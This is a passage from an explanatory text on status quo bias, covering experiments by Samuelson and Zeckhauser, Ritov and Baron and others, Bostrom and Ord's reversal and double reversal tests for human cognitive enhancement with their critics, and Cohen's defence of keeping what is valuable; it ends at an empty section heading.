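All four investments were most popular when the great-uncle had already chosen them. The groups were small, and only the result for municipal bonds was statistically significant on its own. But the pattern recurred in questions about job offers, bids and budgets. Samuelson and Zeckhauser made 54 comparisons between how often students kept an option and how often they switched to it. The difference was significant at the 10% level in 31 of them, whereas chance alone would produce about five.

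Pooling the answers gave a simple formula. If a share N of people would choose an option when there is no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N choose it when another option is. With two equally popular options, the status quo gets about 59% of the choices. With four, it gets about 38% and each of the others about 21%. An option's gain over N from being the status quo is largest when N is small.

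Another question measured the effect in rent. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the older building would pay extra rent for the newer one, on average about 10% of the newer building's rent. Those already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave.

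Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each, after publishing their plan. They found strong support for the bias in the investment question, a question about dividing a safety budget and one about academic jobs, but little in a question about the colour of a car.

### Harvard staff and their health plans

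Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. In 1980, 62% of the Harvard employees with a health plan had the standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan. By 1986 Harvard offered eight plans, and most of the alternatives were health maintenance organisations, which provide care through their own network of doctors. Yet only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year.

People may keep a plan for years because they like it, so a low rate of switching is not evidence of bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared long-standing employees with new ones, who had to choose a plan from the same list. They divided both groups by age because older people tended to prefer Blue Cross.

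| Age | New members choosing standard Blue Cross, 1985–86 | Members since 1979 or earlier with standard Blue Cross |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6% | 27% |
| 32–41 | 12% | 33% |
| 42–51 | 23% | 43% |
| 52–61 | 25% | 50% |

About ten times as many people would have had to switch health plans each year for the older employees' choices to come close to those of the newcomers.

This is a large gap, but status quo bias may not explain all of it. An employee who left Blue Cross for one of the new organisations might have to give up a familiar doctor, but a newcomer to the area would not. In 1985 Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, and 466 members of the standard plan moved to it in one year, more than the number of employees who made any change of plan the following year. Evidently many Blue Cross members were willing to switch if they could keep their doctor,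 or if they could understand the new plan without much study.

The evidence from pensions is weaker. American university staff could divide their retirement contributions between TIAA, which held mostly bonds and property loans, and CREF, a fund of shares. They could change the division for future contributions every year at no cost. In a survey, only 28% had ever changed it, although the returns on the two funds had varied widely. But new members divided their money in much the same way as existing members of the same age, so comparing the two groups, as was done at Harvard, gives little evidence of bias here. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that this test can detect a bias only if the choices of new members change over time.

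Only a third of those surveyed thought their original division had been an informed choice, and a quarter called it a guess. This casts doubt on one defence of the people who never changed it, that they had analysed the choice carefully once and could then reasonably leave it alone.

### Reliable and unreliable electricity

The reliability of an electricity supply has no separate price, so in the late twentieth century electricity companies used surveys to find out how much customers valued it. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, investigated whether customers' existing service distorted their answers. They surveyed about 1,500 customers in California in two groups, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was their present service. The customers were told that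 their answers would help determine company policy.

*Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) summarises the results. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred their existing service and 5.7% preferred the less reliable service at a 30% lower price. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their existing service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at a 30% higher price. If the two groups had similar tastes, similar shares of each should have wanted the reliable service. Instead, a company that surveyed only one group would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that surveyed only the other.

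The groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, but they had not been randomly assigned to their service, and they had lived with it. Kahneman and colleagues concede that customers with frequent power cuts might have learned to cope with them, or even to enjoy them. Households with a steady supply may likewise have bought equipment that depends on it. The study is therefore strong evidence that people favour what they have, but weaker evidence that this preference is a mistake.

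### Why people stay put

There can be good reasons to keep the status quo. Any change may carry a transition cost, the one-off cost of moving from one state to another, and the new state has to be better by more than that. Experience is another reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a model in which a shopper chooses between two brands that look equally good. If the first one the shopper tries works, the shopper should keep buying it, because the other might not. The status quo can also be evidence about what is best if somebody competent chose it.

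The psychological explanation of status quo bias that researchers cite most often is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. In Sunstein's example, it makes a new drug's side effects count for more than its cures. If losses count about twice as much as gains, as Kahneman and colleagues estimate for small and moderate sums of money, a change must do about twice as much good as harm before it seems worthwhile.

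They illustrate this with an experiment on 77 students. Some received a mug and named the price at which they would sell it. Others received nothing and chose between a mug and money at each of a series of prices. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so their choices were economically identical. The typical owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, but the typical chooser preferred the money at anything above $3.12. The researchers assigned the mugs at random, so the owners were not people who especially liked mugs. They had also owned the mugs too briefly to learn anything useful about them.

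Even this may not be an error. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, discuss a similar experiment in which about 90% of students kept whichever gift they had received, a mug or a chocolate bar. They suggest that the students may have become attached to their gifts, and it is not irrational to keep something you have grown fond of. This defence does not extend to judgements about which policy is better for everyone, because those should be based on consequences rather than personal attachment. Another experiment, described by Kahneman and colleagues, also provides some evidence against the defence. In it, 56% of students who had been given a pen chose to keep it over two chocolate bars, while only 24% of students who had not been given a pen chose one. Yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did, so they seem to have disliked giving the pen up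 more than they liked having it.

In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) argues that loss aversion is not needed to explain status quo bias. He proposes that people need a motive to change and often stay where they are because they have no clear preference between the options. He asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being able to exchange it, with no real effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion does not predict this, since people don't regard swapping one quarter for another as a loss.

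Keeping the coin is harmless because the two coins are worth the same, but inertia does harm when another option is better and a little thought would reveal it. Thinking takes effort, and attention is limited. An employee who understands one health plan may compare it with only one or two others, which gives the present plan an advantage unrelated to its quality. The annual statements from TIAA may have had a similar effect, since they projected a member's pension only for the member's current division of contributions.

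Fear of regret may contribute to status quo bias, as it may to omission bias. People may also want to stand by their earlier decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to lease aircraft for an airline in two successive years. They could change the fleet at no cost. In one version, 87% leased a large fleet when the first year's forecast was good, but 66% did when the good forecast came in the second year, after a bad one. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect.

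These causes are difficult to separate because few studies exclude more than one or two of the good reasons for staying put. The Harvard comparison controls for changes in the plans on offer, but not for attachment to a doctor. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire largely removes transition costs, and they argue that it shows a bias even where nothing encourages people to think in terms of gains and losses, as in the questions about the safety budget, the car colour and the aircraft leases. The car colour result did not replicate well, the leases gave mixed results, and they admit that students might have assumed there was a good reason for the existing budget. In the job question, as Xiao and colleagues note, participants may have assumed they knew more about their present employer. The investment question is the cleanest of the replicated cases, because participants were told the odds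 for the shares and that changing would cost almost nothing, but it does not rule out loss aversion or regret.

### Defaults

A default is what a person gets by not choosing. The American states of New Jersey and Pennsylvania unintentionally tested the effect of defaults when they began to offer drivers a choice between full insurance and a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue. New Jersey drivers got the cheaper policy unless they asked for the full one, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full policy by default. Xiao and colleagues report that about 20% of New Jersey drivers chose the full right to sue, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but an earlier experiment that presented the two schemes as hypothetical choices had found a gap in the same direction, of 23% against 53%.

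Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 data sets and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Defaults had more effect when people took them as a recommendation. Following a recommendation can be sensible if the person who set the default knows more than you do, so a default effect is not automatically a bias.

Publication bias may have inflated such averages. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated that nudges, including defaults, had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Nudges change how a choice is presented but keep every option available. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the estimate fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults,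 the corrected evidence was inconclusive. Cases such as the insurance policies make it hard to believe that defaults never matter, but the published average is a poor guide to how much they will matter in a new case.

### When doing nothing brings change

Researchers need a situation that will change unless somebody intervenes if they are to separate a preference for the existing state from a reluctance to act. Ritov and Baron (1992) created several in *Status-quo and omission biases*. In one, four investors discover that they would each have been $1,200 better off with different shares. Twenty students ranked the investors by how bad each would feel. A higher average rank in this table means feeling less bad.

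| Investor | What he did | Result | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Considered switching but did nothing | Kept his shares | 3.35 |
| George | Switched | Changed shares | 2.05 |
| Frank | Did not object when his manager proposed a switch | Changed shares | 2.20 |
| Henry | Objected when his manager proposed a switch | Kept his shares | 1.40 |

Paul and George come from Kahneman and Tversky's 1982 study of regret. People may expect George to feel worse because he acted or because his situation changed. The story of Frank and Henry separates these explanations, because Frank let a change happen and Henry acted to prevent one. If change caused the worse feelings, Frank should feel worse, but the students thought Henry would. Across five such stories, 14 of the 20 students usually expected the person who acted to prevent the change to feel worse, and 4 usually expected the person who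 let it happen to feel worse.

Ritov and Baron gave 50 people choices about matters such as library rules and medical insurance policies. They varied which option was the status quo and, separately, which one people would get by doing nothing. When changing the outcome of doing nothing changed a person's choice, the shift favoured inaction 72% of the time. When changing the status quo changed their choice, the shift favoured the status quo 51% of the time, no better than chance.

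In a final experiment with 25 people, the status quo would change unless they objected. They let the change happen in 27% of cases where they had earlier preferred the existing option, but blocked it in only 10% of cases where they had preferred the new one. Reluctance to act therefore had a stronger effect here than attachment to the status quo.

The samples were small, little was at stake, and the researchers had made the options about equally attractive, so a slight preference for inaction could decide the choice. People also had no time to get used to a status quo they had only read about on a computer screen. Ritov and Baron accept that familiarity might matter more in real life. Even in their experiment, when both options required an act, 62% of the shifts favoured the status quo.

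Schweitzer (1994), in *Disentangling Status Quo and Omission Effects*, found that people sometimes preferred the existing state even when keeping it required action. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, also found a status quo bias that did not depend on omission bias. The electricity survey may be further evidence of such a bias, since customers had to mark an answer whether or not they wanted to keep their service. Together, the results suggest that both biases exist, and that reluctance to act explains much of what earlier studies called status quo bias.

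The difference matters when doing nothing would change the existing state, as with the approaching hurricane. If Ritov and Baron's results apply to such cases, many people who believe they are protecting the existing state will let it disappear, because protecting it would require them to act.

Based on their results, Ritov and Baron also suggest requiring legislators to decide either way whether to keep a law. Some laws expire after a fixed period unless legislators renew them. This stops bad laws from surviving through neglect, but it also lets good laws lapse through neglect, because inaction now ends a law.

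### When people prefer to act

Goalkeepers facing a penalty seem to have the opposite bias. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli et al., 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top-level football. The goalkeeper jumped left or right 94% of the time, although 29% of the kicks went to the centre. Goalkeepers who stayed in the centre saved a third of the kicks, while those who jumped saved about 13%. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that jumping is the norm, so conceding a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who has stood still.

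The goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 18 times, so the figure of one third is based on six saves. If they stayed there more often, kickers would also aim for the corners more. The study therefore suggests that goalkeepers should stand still more often, but does not show that they should always do so.

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The inaction effect in the psychology of regret*, found that earlier results can reverse the usual tendency to regret action more than inaction. They asked people about football coaches who changed their team or kept it the same before losing a match. When the team had not lost before, people expected more regret from the coach who had made changes. When the team had lost its previous match, they expected more from the coach who had changed nothing. After a bad result, people expect a response, and failing to respond seems to need an excuse.

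Zeckhauser, who had helped introduce the idea of status quo bias, later studied action bias with Anthony Patt. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000), they surveyed people about hypothetical environmental choices and found that people like to be the cause of an improvement. When respondents could help only one site, they tended to improve a site rather than prevent one from deteriorating, although loss aversion predicts the opposite.

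A recent disaster may weaken or even reverse people's reluctance to act. After an accident, an official who leaves the rules alone may expect to be blamed, like a coach who fields the same team after a loss. The official may expect less blame for imposing a ban, even one that does more harm than the danger it removes.

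## Raising human intelligence: the reversal test and the double reversal test

Samuelson and Zeckhauser detected status quo bias by giving groups of students different starting points and comparing the groups' choices. This method doesn't work for questions about humanity as a whole, because everyone who answers them lives with the same status quo. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for such questions. It compares one person's answers to two questions instead of comparing the answers of two groups.

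Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. They imagine genetic engineering, but the argument doesn't depend on the method, and "intelligence" could stand for memory, musical talent or any other mental ability. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, and leave aside moral rules that might forbid the technology regardless of its results.

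Many people think raising human intelligence would have bad consequences, such as cleverer people getting bored sooner, inventing worse weapons or oppressing anyone who had not been enhanced. Some critics also doubt the benefits. Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, argued that greater intelligence raises a person's social status only while most other people lack it, and asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. Supporters of enhancement find this puzzling, since hardly anyone objects to education on the same grounds. They suspect the critics of a bias against new things, though the critics can accuse them of the opposite bias. Both sides have to rely partly on intuition, because nobody can calculate the long-run effects on society.

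### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suggest asking the critics whether it would be good to lower human intelligence by some safe method. Most would say no. They would then be committed to the view that the present level is a local optimum, a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.

The reversal test turns this into a general procedure. When someone thinks that changing a quantity would have bad overall consequences, the next step is to consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, "the onus is on those who reach these conclusions" to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

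The rationale is easiest to see on a graph of how good the consequences are at each value of the quantity. The curve may have several peaks, but almost every point lies on a slope, where a change in one direction would improve the consequences. Unless something has moved the present value towards a peak, it would be at one only by coincidence.

People who would welcome a move in the opposite direction pass the reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they did not design. He also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children, so he is not claiming the present amount is ideal.

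The US President's Council on Bioethics had more difficulty. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and asked whether the past century's gains in lifespan had already gone too far. It said it would not want to reverse those gains, but did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either. It then noted that average US life expectancy had risen by thirty years while the maximum lifespan had hardly changed, and dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord reply that the maximum raises the same question, and that if both a longer and a shorter maximum would be worse, the Council should say why.

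The smaller the change, the greater the coincidence if both raising and lowering intelligence would be harmful. Suppose there is one best average level of intelligence, and consequences worsen equally fast on either side of it. Raising intelligence by d points and lowering it by d points are both harmful only if the present level is within d/2 points of the best one. For a change of 2 IQ points, the best average would have to lie between 99 and 101, since the present average is 100 by definition. For a change of 40 points, it could lie anywhere between 80 and 120, which is much more plausible. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. Someone can oppose a huge increase in intelligence and an equally huge decrease without implying that a small increase would be bad.

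### Four possible explanations

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that a critic might offer, and argue that none of them succeeds for intelligence.

The first is that evolution has already found the best value. This is plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have eliminated ratios that worked badly. But it holds only under demanding conditions. The trait must matter in the same way now as in the Stone Age, and having more of it must have the same drawbacks. Evolution must also have had time to find the best value, and the value that was best for leaving descendants must also be best for living well.

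These conditions do not hold for intelligence. Modern life requires reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material, which life on the savanna did not. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some useful traits may depend on several mutations that never happened to occur together. And evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may include a capacity for cruelty. The changes in skills, food and childbirth are reasons to think that the best level of intelligence is higher than it used to be. The other two points are reasons to think only that the present level may be wrong, in either direction.

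A critic can instead appeal to transition costs. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the units Americans use, but for the United States the costs of switching might exceed the benefits. A critic who argues this way can defend keeping the present value without claiming that it is the best one. The same argument applies to height. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and existing clothes, buildings and vehicles would be too small.

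More intelligent people might need new school curricula, tax rules and games, and enhanced children might not get on so well with unenhanced parents. Bostrom and Ord answer that these costs would arise once, whereas the benefits would be permanent. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and clever children often grow up with less clever parents. The size of the benefits matters more than their permanence, because the benefits of the metric system would be permanent too. Greater intelligence could bring cures for diseases and answers to scientific questions. But Bostrom and Ord concede that nobody could weigh every transition cost against every gain, and that status quo bias might also distort an intuitive estimate of the balance. They devised the double reversal test partly for this reason.

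The argument from risk is that a level of intelligence may be worth keeping even if it is probably not the best, if a mistake in changing it would do much more harm than a success would do good. Bostrom and Ord accept this when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. But they deny that uncertainty alone favours the status quo, because the results may also be better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Greater intelligence might also help humanity deal with pandemics and dangers that nobody yet understands, so it could reduce some risks while creating others.

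The story of the tribe is less convincing than it looks, because the people judging how things turned out are the ones who benefited. Human intelligence has also produced nuclear weapons. Still, the story illustrates Sunstein's point that people easily overlook the benefits they give up by not changing.

Other philosophers who have studied the risks of enhancement also think those risks need to be weighed against the benefits. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, argues that the possible harms are a stronger reason against enhancement than the reasons critics usually give, but that even they are not obviously decisive. Browne and Clarke (2019), in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, discuss the objection that enhancement is liable to go wrong and leave people worse off than intended. Opponents sometimes add that the change would be irreversible,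 or that new things are especially likely to backfire. Browne and Clarke conclude that the objection is much weaker than opponents suppose.

The remaining explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, we have no general reason to create people merely because their lives would be very good. We would therefore have no reason, on this view, to use a technology that caused more intelligent people to be born in place of those who would otherwise have been born and did nothing for anybody else.

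Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could find cures and look after them in old age. They also point out that nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to select embryos for a disorder that causes severe mental disability. Anyone who agrees and also holds a person-affecting view needs to explain why the same reasons do not favour selecting for higher intelligence.

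For people already alive, a person-affecting view supports at least a modest enhancement. Nobody thinks it would be good to eat lead paint and become less intelligent, so it would be strange if becoming slightly more intelligent were bad too. A very large enhancement might change someone so much that they became a different person, which could be bad for the original one. But children also change profoundly as they grow up, and we do not think this is bad for them.

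### The poisoned water supply

The double reversal test starts with an imagined disaster. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage in everyone has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously take it.

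Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water, and the brain damage will gradually heal. Since the therapy is permanent, everyone will end up more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this by putting more poison in the water or by having brain surgery. If people do nothing, they will end up in the same state as if they had taken the therapy without any poisoning. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let that state come about after the poisoning, it would also have been good to bring it about in a world where the water was always clean.

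The double reversal test applies to someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad. It consists of two questions. If an outside cause were about to change the quantity, should we intervene to keep it where it is? If so, and the outside cause later began to disappear, should we undo our intervention? Answering yes to the first question and no to the second gives a strong initial case for making the intervention even without the outside cause.

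The two questions differ in which kind of status quo people preserve. When the poison arrives, the default course would make people less intelligent, so they intervene to preserve the existing state. When it leaves, they do nothing, which preserves the default course but changes the existing state. Someone who wanted only to protect the existing level of intelligence would have to put the poison back. Anyone unwilling to do this evidently does not think that the level has to stay where it is.

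The test does not always favour change. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, people might use growth hormone to stay the same height. Once the threat had passed, they might reasonably stop taking the hormone instead of letting everyone grow taller, since taller people would no longer fit their clothes and cars. Bostrom and Ord think such judgements already take account of evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. Someone who says that, all things considered, people should not undo the therapy has presumably weighed what would happen to schools, families and everything else if everyone became more intelligent.

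Christian Weidemann, who discussed the test in a 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics, thinks it can obscure transition costs. He thinks the most important question in practice may be whether an enhancement's benefits outweigh the cost of introducing it. The best reply is that most of these costs arise in both scenarios. Schools have to adapt to more intelligent pupils whether the pupils became more intelligent through therapy alone or because a poison disappeared after therapy.

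Some costs do differ, however. Let K be the cost of giving everyone the therapy, L the harm from the brain damage it would offset, and R the cost of undoing the therapy later. Let N be the net benefit of being more intelligent than people are now, after subtracting the cost of adapting to it. N may be negative. Then:

- Using the therapy against the poison is worthwhile if L > K.
- Leaving it in place when the poison goes is better than undoing it if N > −R.
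- Using it when there has never been any poison is worthwhile only if N > K.

If L is 100, K is 10, N is 5 and R is 5, people should use the therapy against the poison and should not undo it afterwards, but they should not use it if there is no poison. Once the poison is gone, they have already paid for the therapy, so its cost no longer counts. Undoing the therapy would add a further cost, which is a reason not to undo it even if higher intelligence is worth nothing.

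This only slightly weakens Bostrom and Ord's own argument. They stipulate that the therapy is safe and affordable, so K is small, and people who refuse to put poison back in the water are not mainly worried about the expense. If K and R are both close to zero, the second and third conditions are practically the same. But for an expensive or dangerous technology, the answers to the two questions would not be enough.

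People might also refuse to put the poison back because of omission bias, or because they think poisoning people is wrong even when it does good. Bostrom and Ord are asking about consequences, but people do not intuitively separate an act's consequences from the act itself. It would be better to ask whether people should be glad or sorry that the poison is disappearing by itself, since that does not require anyone to act. Most people would presumably say glad, so the conclusion about intelligence still holds.

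A critic could object that direct enhancement would set a precedent, while repairing the effects of a poison would not. Bostrom and Ord answer by imagining a series of such disasters. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the damage and the poison later disappears, until average intelligence is far above today's level. They ask when people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. A critic who thinks the best level is somewhere above the present one can reply that people should have stopped there, but that critic has already accepted that some increase would be good.

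### Who has to prove what

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof it creates. He also claims that they missed one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

Bostrom and Ord's wording of the reversal test needs two corrections, neither of which affects the test's rationale. First, they require critics to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. But someone can grant that metric units would be an improvement and still oppose the switch because it would cost too much. Bostrom and Ord accept such arguments, so they should require critics to explain either why the present value is best or why it should be kept anyway. Second, they should specify that the two opposite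 changes must be of similar size.

The burden of proof is harder to assign, because people can oppose raising human intelligence while making different claims. Some predict that it would make the world worse, while others say only that nobody has shown it would make the world better. The reversal test challenges only the first group, because they have made a prediction that they should be able to defend.

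Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, takes the second position. He argues that accusing opponents of status quo bias "turns the question on its head", because anyone who claims to improve something should first show that the change is an improvement. He is right that the reversal test does not show this, since opponents who cannot explain their position may still be right. But opponents have a burden too. Saying that the benefits are unproven does not show that doing without them is safe, and opponents still have to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete.

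Bostrom and Ord also draw a stronger conclusion than the test supports. They say that if people's considered judgements change after they take the test, their earlier judgements must have been biased. But someone might change their mind because the second question brought up something they had not thought about. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* makes the more cautious claim that status quo bias plausibly explains part of the aversion to enhancement. Its example is coffee, a stimulant that some countries once banned. People have become less suspicious of coffee, although this may be partly because they learned that it was fairly safe.

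The four explanations were Bostrom and Ord's best attempt to meet the burden on their opponents' behalf, and they knew of no others in the literature. But there are other possible explanations. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, for example, thought that valuable things deserve to be kept even when something slightly better could replace them. Somebody may also have set the quantity deliberately. If you have adjusted the heating until you are comfortable, it is no coincidence that you would dislike both a warmer and a colder room.

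Bostrom and Ord noticed that the test seems less able to change people's minds about economic policy. They suggest that people are less biased about economics because they have more experience of thinking about economic change. Deliberate adjustment may be another reason. Governments adjust taxes and spending in search of a good balance, so it is less surprising if the present level is near a local optimum. Nobody has adjusted average human intelligence in this way. A new explanation of this kind does not refute the test, since the test is meant to get people to give their explanations, but it could refute the claim that opponents of enhancement have none.

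The test works only for a quantity that can go both up and down, so it does not apply to a decision such as demolishing a building, which has no opposite. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, doubts that the test suits even intelligence, on the grounds that treating something as continuous requires a numerical scale. Bostrom and Ord can reply that people need only understand what a little more or a little less would mean, as they do with memory. They claim that the test applies in principle to any continuous quantity, but accept that its usefulness will vary from case to case.

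The test also cannot detect an unjustified preference for change. Someone who supports every new technology passes because they never reject change in both directions. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, uses "progress bias" to mean the various causes of unwarranted optimism about science and technology, and proposes a separate test for it. He argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on people's attitudes to new technology, and that it may not be an especially important cause of irrational decisions.

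### Changing one thing at a time

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objects to the whole way of thinking behind the reversal test. In *If and Then* (2007), he accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. He concedes that this criticism does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test, but thinks that test shows even more clearly what is wrong with their approach. He sees a human being as the product of a history, not a collection of quantities that somebody can optimise "in isolation of each other".

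Nordmann's first complaint is unfair, since Bostrom and Ord allow several ways of rejecting enhancement without claiming that human nature is perfect. His point about isolation is more serious. When several features have developed together, changing any one of them alone, in either direction, can make things worse. Lengthening or shortening one of a person's legs by an inch would be equally bad, because its present length matches the other leg. Lengthening both legs might be harmless.

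The best reply is that Nordmann's point is the kind of explanation the reversal test invites. Bostrom and Ord ask about overall consequences, which include any effect of greater intelligence on the rest of a person's life. A critic therefore has to identify what intelligence is matched to, as one leg is matched to the other, and Nordmann does not. People also already differ a good deal in intelligence, and the more intelligent do not usually seem to suffer from a mismatch.

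He also objects to debating enhancement before there is evidence that the technology is coming. He writes that people who want action on global warming have to show that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord put the burden on people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future. His objection may be a good reason to spend less time on the subject. But Bostrom and Ord ask whether an enhancement would be good if it existed, and someone who answers that it would be bad is already taking part in that debate.

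Birch, whose earlier work Bostrom and Ord had criticised, objects that they treat different kinds of harm as the same. Raising intelligence might threaten equality and lowering it might threaten justice, so a person could oppose both for unrelated reasons. This is possible, but the reversal test does not require the reasons to be related. Too much salt and too little harm you in different ways, and there is still a best amount in between. Birch would need to explain why the harm to equality from a small increase in intelligence outweighs the benefits.

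Bostrom and Ord consider the concern that the enhancement would increase inequality if only the rich could afford it. They suggest asking whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Anyone who says no, but still opposes the enhancement, has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for society. They also ask whether, when only elites could get an education, it would have been better to teach nobody to read.

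They acknowledge one exception. If a person's welfare is exactly average, both improving it and reducing it would make society less equal, so the present value is a local optimum for equality. Even then, the loss of equality would have to outweigh the benefit to the person.

Birch also suggests that people may value intelligence only because present society rewards it, in which case wanting more of it is itself a form of status quo bias. The argument in Kahane and Savulescu's *Normal Human Variation* (2015) avoids this problem because it does not assume that more is better. Evolution and social pressures have largely set the natural levels of our capacities, regardless of our values. Those levels are therefore unlikely to be the best by our values, whatever they are, so there is some initial reason to raise or lower them. This supports the rationale of the reversal test but leaves open which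 direction would be an improvement.

### When one direction may bring ruin

Bostrom and Ord answer the argument from risk by pointing out that a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. This is a good answer when the possible gains and losses are of similar size, or when people can reverse a change that goes badly. It is much weaker when a change in one direction might end in ruin, because people could not undo the damage, and being equally unsure about gains and losses does not make them equally large.

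The possibility of ruin can also make the present value a local optimum without any coincidence. Suppose that raising some quantity is beneficial up to a point, beyond which it destroys everything, and nobody knows where that point is. People have some evidence that the present value is safe because they have lived with it for a long time, but they have no such evidence about higher values.

Suppose one step up would make the future 1% better if humanity survives, but carries a 2% chance of ruin. If the value of the future is now 1, its expected value after the step is 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99. One step down would also reduce the expected value to 0.99, because it would make the future 1% worse without making it any safer, the present level being safe already. Since both steps are worse than no change, someone who rejects both can meet the reversal test without status quo bias.

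This defence of the status quo depends on evidence that the present value is safe. If the quantity reached that value only recently, the danger has had little time to appear. Even a long record of survival may be less reassuring than it seems, because if everyone had died, nobody would be left to examine the record.

It also depends on the danger lying in only one direction. Bostrom and Ord argue that this is doubtful for intelligence, because a more intelligent humanity might be better at preventing other catastrophes. Suppose there is already a 10% chance of ruin from other causes, so the expected value of the future is 0.90 if nobody changes anything. If the step up cuts that chance to 7% but adds its own 2% risk, the expected value rises to 1.01 × 0.98 × 0.93, or about 0.92, and taking the step is better than staying put. If it cuts the chance only to 9.5%, the expected value is a little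 under 0.90, and staying put is slightly better.

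## An old college and an undammed valley: reasons to keep what exists

Transition costs are one reason to keep something even when a better alternative is possible. A more basic reason is that valuable things deserve to be kept because they already exist.

### Cohen's college

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen taught at All Souls College, Oxford, a research college with no undergraduates. In the *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's papers, Otsuka (2012) recalls that a proposal to accept outside funding prompted Cohen to work out why the college should stay as it was. In one version of the resulting paper, Cohen used a fictional college instead because he feared that readers would mock the argument as a plea for his own elite institution.

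Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. If a reform would make All Souls College better at promoting research but destroy its character, Cohen thinks there is a reason not to reform it, even if the new college would be somewhat better. He doesn't object to every change, because a college can change a good deal and remain the same college. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, point out that electricity and plumbing did not threaten the identity of All Souls, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would, even if it were built slowly.

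A person who would destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one values the statue only for the beauty it contains. Cohen thinks we should also value the statue as the particular thing it is, and he calls this its particular value. He distinguishes it from personal value, which depends on a thing's relation to somebody, as with a bride's wedding dress.

The most persuasive comparison is with love. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) cites the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has reason to regret losing his first children, however good the new ones are.

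The reason to keep what exists can be outweighed. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the condition as a formula: replace x with y only if y − x is greater than the particular value of x. If the college is worth 100 and has a particular value of 10, a replacement must be worth more than 110. Cohen admitted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", because it sometimes means accepting less value overall. In a passage quoted by Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, he asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight the reason should have. Without some idea of the weight, the argument cannot settle a close case.

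### Whether this is just status quo bias

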